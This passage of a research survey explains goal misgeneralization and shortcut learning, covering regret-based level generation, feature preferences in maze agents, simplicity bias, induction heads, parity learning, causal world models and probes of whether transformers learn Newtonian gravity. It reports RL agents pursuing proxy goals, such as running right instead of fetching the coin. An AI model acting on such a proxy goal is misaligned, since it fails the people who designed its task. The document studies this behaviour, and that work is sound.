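The first inequality holds because the adversary could have picked the deployment distribution. The second is the bound that training achieved. The final equality holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy plays every level perfectly and has no regret. The agent's loss after deployment is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, however rare the disambiguating levels were in training.

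In the maze with ten branches, if the coin is outside branch 10 in 1% of levels, an agent that always enters branch 10 has an average regret of only 0.01. But an adversary that maximizes regret can choose only those levels, however rare they are, and the agent's regret is then 1. To reduce it, the agent has to go to wherever the coin is.

The adversary selects mazes for high regret instead of low reward because one that minimized reward could pick mazes where the cheese is walled off, which teach the agent nothing. Such mazes have zero regret, since even the best policy scores 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against a reward-minimizing adversary can still allow goal misgeneralization.

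The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and the reward has to be correct in all of them, including strange ones the designer may never have looked at. The guarantee is also weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level, because no policy can then be perfect on every level. Training against the worst levels then gives the agent little reason to improve on the easier ones it may meet later.

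### Where regret-based training worked and where it failed

Actual training methods only approximate the ideal adversary, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them. The simpler one, a form of *prioritized level replay*, samples levels from the ordinary training distribution, keeps those where the agent's estimated regret is highest, and trains the agent on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. The researchers tested each method with the exact regret and with an estimate based on the best result so far.

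They ran these methods in their three maze games. The first is the one with the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in disambiguating levels. They tested only on disambiguating levels.

With the cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be disambiguating, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret did best and was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In most cases the adversaries picked disambiguating levels far more often than chance, as the theory predicts.

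But the theorem guarantees success at any share of disambiguating levels, and the other combinations each failed below some threshold. Replay can't repeat a level that has never come up. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a disambiguating one, so ACCEL couldn't produce any when the training distribution had none. With edits that could do this, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at a share of zero. This works even if the designer doesn't know the proxy, as long as the edits can change the cheese's position.

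The worst result came in keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The estimate was unreliable in that game, and ACCEL's extra freedom to create levels seems to have hurt performance by letting it follow the bad estimates further. ACCEL's near-perfect results relied on exact regret, which is rarely available outside a synthetic world, so this remedy most needs better estimates.

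### Is the goal in the agent or in the description?

A sceptic can object that these agents have no goals at all. A CoinRun policy turns pixels into button presses, and "it is trying to go right" is an observer's interpretation. jbkjr and Langosco acknowledged this and used the term "behavioral objective" informally, in the spirit of the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had purposes.

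Later definitions are more exact, though all of them still concern behaviour. Langosco and colleagues first ask whether a trajectory $\tau$ looks more like the work of an agent than of a device. If it does, they infer which goal $R$ the agent is pursuing from

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),$$

where $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is how likely each goal seemed beforehand and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is how likely an agent with that goal would be to behave this way. The answer depends on the list of candidates. In their grid world, every candidate was a square to reach, so "keep moving right" could not have come out on top whatever the agent did.

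Shah and colleagues define a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. They call a model capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, and those goals can change with the setting, so an agent need not have one true goal under this definition.

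They illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It looks for weights on cost, number of stops and night flights that explain her past choices. Alice wants cheap daytime flights and above all no stops, which corresponds to weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain the same choices equally well, because the flights she chose were also non-stop. An assistant with those weights prefers expensive night flights, and in the test it books the worst flight on offer. The weight on cost could equally be 0.999 instead of 1, and the assistant would make the same bookings.

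Definitions like these let a researcher predict that an agent will run to the right in levels like those tested, and distinguish this behavior from incompetence. They are not enough to conclude that the network represents the goal internally, or that it would find another route to the goal if the usual one were blocked. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve some objective.

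The researchers' examination of the CoinRun agent's network shows why an agent shouldn't be assumed to have a single goal. The network has an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come, which training uses to improve the actor. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a passable end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, even though the actor always went through it. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The actor's proxy determines what the agent does, so a researcher who had studied only the critic would have named the wrong goal.

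Another way to meet the objection is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this in a small grid where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests on what the agent observes that ends in an action. The tree showed that the policy could solve this one layout but had not learned the general task of avoiding lava and reaching the goal. The researchers then built test grids with the goal and lava in new places. Because the tree is so small, people can read the tests that lead to each move without having to decide whether the agent "wants" the corner.

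## What decides whether training produces the intended rule or a shortcut?

In CoinRun, most of the failures were prevented when 2% of the training levels were disambiguating, but two of the maze games needed about 10%, so the share of such levels only partly explains which rule a network learns. The result also depends on how noticeable the cues are, what the network learned earlier, how complicated each rule is and how much the training data vary.

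### Noticeable features and earlier goals

In the main experiment by Brown and Young, each training maze contained a single object, such as a red cross. An agent earns the same reward there whether it follows the rule "go to red things", "go to crosses" or "go to red crosses". The training therefore does not determine what the agent will do when it meets a red diamond and a blue cross together.

The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on a second goal, which could be any of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. Further agents, whose training mazes also contained an unrewarded object, brought the total to 298.

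In the test, every agent faced all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. It played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first. They then gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that the chance of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ depends only on the difference:

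$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

The agents' choices were largely consistent, although nothing in training had required this. An inconsistent agent might usually choose a cross over a ring, a ring over a plus, and a plus over a cross, and no set of scores could describe those preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairings correctly predicted its favourite in 89.73% of the rest, leaving out near-ties.

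Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on red diamonds went mainly for red. Langosco and colleagues' agent also followed colour when it chose a yellow gem over a red line. The shortcut therefore depends on which shape competes with which colour, so a general preference for shape is not enough to predict it.

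Earlier goals often persisted through later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though the second stage rewarded neither.

When an agent was trained on two goals in sequence and the goals shared a feature, it learned less about what was new in the second. After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone did. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but it made little difference when they had nothing in common.

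### Predicting preferences from training history

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young propose *latent policy gradients*, a method that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, equal to the total number of colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them.

Let $\phi$ be the list of an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. Let $w$ be the ten numbers. A matrix $S$ determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the value of others. The value of an object is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, and in a maze with only the goal object $g$, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

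$$p = \frac{e^{v_g}}{1+e^{v_g}}.$$

Simulated training adjusts $w$ in 100 small steps to increase

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when $p = 1/2$, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and $\tau$ sets the strength of this effect. A second training stage starts from the $w$ that the first produced. To predict a choice between objects $a$ and $b$, the method gives the outcomes "$a$", "$b$" and "neither" probabilities in the ratio $e^{v_a} : e^{v_b} : 1$. An outer loop then fits $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$, 57 numbers in total, to the choices that real agents made. All 298 agents share these values.

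The direction of each training step explains the effect of earlier goals. Differentiating $J$ gives

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v_g)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi_g,$$

so $w$ stops changing when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, whichever features that value comes from. If an agent already values red, a red cross starts out partly valuable, and there is less left to learn about crosses. The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning makes a similar prediction.

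A simplified numerical example shows this. Every feature learns equally fast without affecting the others, all values start at 0, and $\tau = 1$, so training stops when the goal's two features add up to 1. Each stage raises both features equally to make up the shortfall.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
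| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so red and cross gain only 0.25 each. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it.

Brown and Young used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction, to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones. They also tested simpler versions of the method.

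| Method of prediction | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Only the last stage counts | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Both stages count, but not their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |

No method that adds up the values of separate features can have an error below 0.125, and the full method comes fairly close to that limit. Most of its advantage comes from keeping track of both goals. Including their order hardly improves the fit to all agents, though it helps more when the method predicts two-stage agents from one-stage ones.

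The experiment used one type of convolutional network, one training algorithm and at most two training stages. Each agent had only one seed, and experiments with toy languages show how much seeds can matter. The many related training histories compensate for this in the averages, but not in comparisons between individual agents. Adding up feature values also suits objects made of a colour and a shape better than goals such as "open the chest only if you have a key".

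### Simple rules and the amount of data

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which is called *simplicity bias*. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses this bias to predict how much data a network needs before it stops relying on a shortcut.

Imagine sending the labels of $N$ images to someone who already has the images. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever further information is needed to correct its predictions. This is a *two-part code*. If the rule $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe and gives the correct label $y_i$ of image $x_i$ a probability of $p(y_i\mid x_i)$, the total length is

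$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i) \;\approx\; L(p) + N\,c(p),$$

where $c(p)$ is the average cost of a label. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves as if it had chosen the rule with the shortest total. The cost of describing a rule is fixed, while the cost of its errors grows with the data, so the best rule can change as $N$ increases.

Suppose the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digits are coloured, and colour alone predicts the label 75% of the time. Let the colour rule take 10 bits to describe and the digit rule 1,000 (both figures are invented). The digit rule is always right, so its labels cost nothing. Under the colour rule each label costs

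$$-0.75\log_2 0.75-0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits},$$

and without any rule each costs 1 bit.

| Training examples | No rule | Colour rule | Digit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | **30** | 34 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | **91** | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **821** | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,633 | **1,000** |

More data first favours the shortcut, which becomes worth describing at 53 examples, and later rules it out. The digit rule takes over when

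$$N > \frac{L_{\text{digit}}-L_{\text{colour}}}{c_{\text{colour}}-c_{\text{digit}}} = \frac{990}{0.811} \approx 1{,}220.$$

If colour predicted the wrong label in only 1% of cases, encoding each label would take 0.081 bits and the switch would come at about 12,250 examples. Rare exceptions can therefore rule out a shortcut, but only with much more data.

More data can also lead a network away from the intended rule. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong, so encoding each label with the digit rule now takes 0.61 bits. Each image also carries a small watermark that reveals which of two sources it came from. Colour means opposite things in the two sources, so watermark and colour together give the label exactly, even when the label is wrong. If that rule takes 5,000 bits to describe, it gives the shortest total description of rule and labels once there are about 6,560 examples. Like the ink marks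 around skin lesions, the watermarks carry information that the intended rule lacks, and a network that learns to use them will fail on images from a new source.

To test these predictions, Marty and colleagues added colours and watermarks to real handwritten digits and trained small networks from scratch on datasets of different sizes. They then shuffled each feature among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy to find out which one a network relied on.

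Each rule's complexity was estimated from how quickly a network learned it when the other features were uninformative. A network that learns a rule slowly makes many poor predictions, and the sum of their excess losses serves as the rule's length in bits. Across different levels of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. As predicted, networks stopped using the colour cue sooner when it was noisier, and took longer to start using watermarks when there were more of them to memorize.

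To some extent, this theory predicts the behaviour of networks from the behaviour of other networks, because "simple" here just means "quick to learn". But the researchers measured each rule separately and then predicted which would win when all were available, so the prediction could have failed. A more serious limitation is that a designer must list the competing rules before measuring them. The theory also predicts a sudden switch from one rule to another, while the real networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

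### Variety without exceptions

In the coloured-digit example, training favours the intended rule because the shortcut makes mistakes on the training data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that more varied data can make a model less likely to learn a shortcut, even one that makes no mistakes in training.

The model reads a sequence of random tokens in which a special trigger token appears twice. At the second trigger, it has to output the token that followed the first. The intended rule is to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it. In a transformer, the part of the attention mechanism that does this is called an *induction head*.

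Each training sequence has $\ell$ filler tokens before the first trigger and another $\ell$ between the answer and the second trigger. The answer comes right after the first trigger, at position $\ell+2$, and the second trigger is at $T = 2\ell+3$, so the answer is always at position $(T+1)/2$. With three filler tokens in each place, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model that always outputs the token at the halfway position is right on every training sequence. The test sequences have unequal numbers of filler tokens in the two places, so the halfway rule fails.

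Variety matters because of how this model represents positions. Each position has its own separate code, so the model has to learn "look halfway" as a list of associations: from 9 to 5, from 11 to 6, and so on. A sequence strengthens only the association for its own length. Every sequence, on the other hand, strengthens the habit of looking just after an earlier trigger, although with $N_{\text{trg}}$ different triggers this learning is divided among them. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with $\ell$ filler tokens, the comparison is roughly between

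$$\max_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{\ell} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}}\sum_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{\ell}.$$

Kawata and colleagues therefore measure variety by the *max-sum ratio*,

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

which is smaller when the data are more varied. They prove that there are two thresholds, both proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ up to constant factors. If $R$ is below the lower one, the trained model copies correctly wherever the triggers are. If $R$ is above the upper one, it fails on some sequences. The theorem leaves open what happens in between.

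The ratio is 1 when every training sequence has $\ell = 3$, and it falls to 0.27 when $\ell$ is equally likely to be any value from 3 to 8. The researchers trained a model with two triggers on each of these datasets. In the model trained on the first dataset, the association from position 9 to position 5 was much stronger than the induction head, while in the model trained on the second, the induction head dominated.

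Longer sequences also reduce the ratio, but they take more computation. If the lengths are equally likely and start at 1, the number of different lengths needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers. The best choice for minimizing computation per sequence is to use lengths from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$ with probabilities proportional to length. With three triggers, the probabilities would be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, giving a ratio of 1/3.

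The proof covers a one-layer transformer that takes a single large training step on each of its two weight matrices. Its input already includes the identity of the previous token, which a normal transformer would need another layer to find. Kawata and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way. Accuracy on the test sequences again rose with the variety of lengths, and the model attended to the halfway position less often, but the change was less abrupt. A model that used relative positions might learn different shortcuts, so the exact threshold may not carry over.

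### When more examples slow learning

Varying the feature that a shortcut uses is different from adding more distinct examples. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) found that more distinct examples could stop a transformer from learning the intended rule within a fixed number of training steps.

The rule is a *parity*. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden set of about half the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only some of those positions doesn't help, because one missing bit can reverse the answer. Paren can make the rule harder by adding bits and less reliable by adding noise.

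He first trained transformers on noiseless parities for 10,000 steps, regardless of dataset size. In a second experiment, he increased the steps in proportion to the data, so that the model saw each example about 320 times. The table gives training accuracy followed by test accuracy, and chance is 50%.

| Distinct examples | 18 bits, fixed steps | 22 bits, steps increase with data |
|---|---|---|
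| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 83% / 50% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 82% / 51% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 90% / 60% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 88% / 60% |
| 240,000 | – | 77% / 70% |

With a fixed number of training steps, the transformer memorized 2,400 examples without learning the rule, and it had not begun to fit the data when given 80,000. Test accuracy alone would not distinguish these failures, although the first requires more data and the second more training. When Paren increased the steps along with the data, the transformer learned the 18-bit parity perfectly from 80,000 examples.

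Some of the slowdown remained at 22 bits, where the model fitted 240,000 examples less well than 24,000 despite ten times as many steps. The extra data still improved its test results, even though they slowed training. Paren also tried training on a tenth of the data before switching to all of it. The best schedule he compared used the smaller set for 90% of the steps.

Fully connected networks reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples. With ten times as many examples, they reached 22 bits in the same number of training steps. They did better than transformers on complicated rules but worse with noisy labels, which they tended to memorize.

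Paren then added five shortcuts to the inputs. These were short parities that each matched the label 60% of the time, while one longer parity always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both types of network fitted the data almost perfectly but generally failed to use the reliable parity once it had 10 or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, making memorization impossible, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse and sometimes learned nothing useful.

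These results are consistent with the predictions of Marty and colleagues, who trained their networks until the networks stopped improving. But they mean that a network may fail to learn the rule its data favour if training ends too soon. The comparison between architectures is less reliable because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks and used different learning rates and regularization.

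### What an agent must know to handle many changes

These experiments examine what a network learns from given training data, while *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must have learned if it does well under many changes to its world.

The world is modeled as a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. A change to the world is a *local intervention*, which sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it without regard to the others, for example by moving an object three squares to the left. Interventions can also be mixed, with each occurring with a given probability.

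Suppose that for every such mixture $\sigma$, the agent's policy $\pi_\sigma$ has a regret of at most $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta,$$

where $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy under that change. Richens and Everitt prove that one can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of the world from the agent's policies alone. For small $\delta$, the error in the model's probabilities grows at most in proportion to $\delta$. If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction is exact for every variable that affects the utility, including variables the agent never sees.

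The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine a doctor who gains 1 by treating a patient with a disease, loses 1 by treating a healthy one, and gets 0 for not treating. A share $p$ of patients have the disease. Now cure a random fraction $r$ of all patients beforehand, and tell the doctor the fraction but not who was cured. The expected value of treating a patient is

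$$(1-r)(2p-1)-r.$$

An optimal doctor stops treating when this value falls below zero. If that happens at $r = 0.375$, then $p = 1/(2(1-r)) = 0.8$, so we can work out how common the disease is from the doctor's decisions alone. If we change the patients' diet and repeat the procedure, a different stopping point shows that diet affects the disease. The general proof uses many such comparisons to recover all the arrows and probabilities.

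Training can produce a shortcut because different causal models can fit the same data. A disease may cause a symptom, or the symptom may cause the disease, and the correlation between them can be the same in either case. A drug that removes the symptom would cure the patient only in the second case. Without further assumptions, an agent can't determine which model is right from untreated patients alone, however many it observes. An agent that predicts correctly both before and after the drug is given must therefore have relied on other data or assumptions.

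The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility. This fits classification, but not a maze in which each move changes the agent's position.
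- The best policy must depend on the state of the world, since otherwise the agent could ignore it.
- The utility function must be known, so the theorem is about the law an agent has learned, not its goal.

The result also holds for "almost all" worlds but not all, because in a few finely tuned cases a variable can change without affecting the best decision. The agent may know which change has occurred, but this makes the result stronger, because an agent that had to work out the change would need at least as much knowledge.

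The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its policies, taken together, contain the same information as one. The theorem does not identify any part of the network that stores this information, and it does not guarantee that training on many different worlds will produce such an agent. If the training data do not reveal the causal structure, no method can make the agent robust to all these changes.

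Later work relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequential tasks in which the agent's actions affect its environment. Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that is not told which world it is in. If two worlds call for different actions at a place the agent must pass through in both, a nearly optimal agent has to arrive there with different memories, because it cannot rely only on what it currently observes. This conclusion is weaker than the original theorem's, since the memories need only distinguish the two worlds. To recover how each action changes the world, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory can predict the agent's success at a range of other goals.

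*General agents contain world models* (2025) varies the goals instead of the environment. It finds that agents that look ahead must learn the probabilities of their actions' effects in order to achieve a wide enough range of goals. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of each action can be optimal without learning them.

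## Does accurate prediction of simulated physics show that a model has learned the law?

A next-token predictor, like an agent that looks only one step ahead, may not need to learn how its world works. Any rule that gives the right next token earns the best possible score, whether or not it is the law behind the data. In the 17th century, for example, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of the planets very accurately from geometric rules, such as that each orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of force that also applies far beyond them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

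### Ten million solar systems

Each training sequence describes one simulated solar system, with a star and one to ten planets. The program draws the masses and the sizes and shapes of the orbits at random, from ranges that include our own solar system, and leaves out the planets' slight pull on one another. It records the position of every body at intervals of a week or six months. Each coordinate then goes into one of 7,000 bins spanning 100 astronomical units (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so a bin is about 2 million kilometres wide.

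The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 in solar systems it had not seen. When it continued an orbit for 100 steps on its own, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

Scores for predicting a planet's next position can't show whether a model has learned Kepler's laws or Newton's, since both give the same positions for a lone planet orbiting a star. To tell them apart, a test has to have the model output something other than the next position.

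### The inductive bias probe

Given a few measurements of some unfamiliar property of planets, a physicist would first try rules based on mass, distance and velocity. The inductive bias probe checks whether a model has the same tendency. It starts from a proposed state $\phi(x)$ for every input $x$. For a planet and its star, the state consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. The simplest version of the probe has a finite number of states and outputs of 0 or 1:

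1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, and give every input the label of its state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small sample of labelled inputs, usually 100.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat this with new labels, 100 times in all, always starting from the original model.
5. Take pairs of inputs and count how often a copy gives both the same prediction.

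Many labellings fit a small sample, so the probe does not mark predictions as right or wrong. It checks only whether they depend on the state. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction of a copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$, the two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big].$$

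R-IB (inductive bias towards respecting state) is high when a model gives the same prediction for inputs in the same state. D-IB (inductive bias towards distinguishing state) is high when it often gives different predictions for inputs in different states. A model that predicts 1 for every input has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, while one that makes an independent random prediction for each input has a good D-IB and a poor R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

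For orbits, the outputs are continuous, and each small dataset uses a different linear function of the state. The researchers measure how similarly the copies extrapolate to two inputs by

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big],$$

which is close to 0 when the predictions are nearly always alike. They calculate the same quantity for an oracle, a linear model or small network that receives the true state and fits the same datasets. They then group the pairs by the oracle's value and average the transformer's value in each group. A model that extrapolated from the true state would match the oracle in every group. The orbit transformer did not come close. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

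The scores depend on how many examples the copies receive. In an Othello version of the test, raising the number from 10 to 500 lowered a transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. Scores are therefore comparable only between models that have had the same amount of fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can destroy information, so a network with a low score may still have contained information about the state before fine-tuning.

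### Five laws of gravity from one network

Force is a more familiar test than random linear functions. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of the eight planets of our solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and asked it for the force at the rest. The predictions were poor. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well, so the labels were sufficient for a model that knew the state.

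The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in 9,000 solar systems. They made the test easy by providing two labelled points from every test orbit and testing only on the points whose states were closest to states in the training data. To find out what law the predictions followed, they applied *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of 1,000 predictions each.

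| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when run on the oracle's predictions.

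The formulas found for the five samples are strong evidence that the transformer's force predictions follow no simple law, but weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search that finds no simple pattern will return whatever odd formula happens to fit best.

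The transformer may have done poorly because a star is so much heavier than its planets that the data reveal little about the masses. The researchers therefore trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, and made the probe easier by providing two outputs from every test orbit. The new transformer still did poorly, and its predicted forces led to the formula $F \propto m_1/e^r$. The researchers also gave five orbits to three 2025 chatbots (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), with 10 of the 450 forces on each orbit but no indication that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, but this experiment was much smaller, involved no fine-tuning, and used models that are now old.

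### Lily pads and Othello boards

Orbits have infinitely many states, so Vafa and colleagues also used worlds with finitely many. The simplest is a lattice, a row of up to five positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". A network reads the calls and predicts the next one. To identify which calls are legal, it must track whether the frog is at either end.

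The second world is Othello. In a random sample of games, two games that reach the same board almost always do so by playing the same moves in a different order. A network that only recognized reordered move lists would therefore seem to know the board. To block this shortcut, the researchers used 210 openings that were all reorderings of one another, so a network could not tell which ones reached the same board by checking whether they contained the same moves.

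The tests covered five kinds of network, including RNNs, LSTMs, Mamba and Mamba-2. RNNs and LSTMs are older recurrent networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a fixed-size memory forward. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a memory. After training, every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time in both worlds.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
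|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The lattice figures are for five positions. Scores were higher with fewer positions, and the transformer consistently did worst. One possible reason is that a transformer can look back at every earlier call, so it depends less on keeping a running record of the frog's position.

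In Othello, learning to predict moves did not improve the transformer's R-IB and made its D-IB worse. Yet the transformer had clearly learned something about the board. After fine-tuning to report which player had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer trained from scratch. Pre-training can therefore make a board-based task much easier to learn, even if the network does not extrapolate from the board when it has only 100 examples. Networks with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and were based on very few networks.

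If the networks do not extrapolate from the board, they may be using something coarser, such as the set of legal next moves. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal next moves, and on a five-position lattice the three middle positions all allow the same calls. Predicting only the next token does not immediately require distinguishing such states. Vafa and colleagues tested this by computing D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second. In both worlds, all five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but still implied exactly the right legal moves.

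*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this pattern to how networks are trained. The error in predicting each move directly strengthens features that help predict that move. Squares that do not affect the next move get no such direct signal. A network can still learn to track them, for instance because they help it predict later moves, but the direct signal favours grouping boards by their legal moves.

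Grouping Othello boards by their legal moves is a shortcut, because two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones two moves later. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes to remove the incentive for this shortcut by training a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The aim is a *belief state*, a summary of the past that is as useful as the full history for predicting everything that follows. The set of legal moves is enough to predict the next token, but a belief state in Othello has to include every square that could affect later moves.

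### Why the transformer missed the force law

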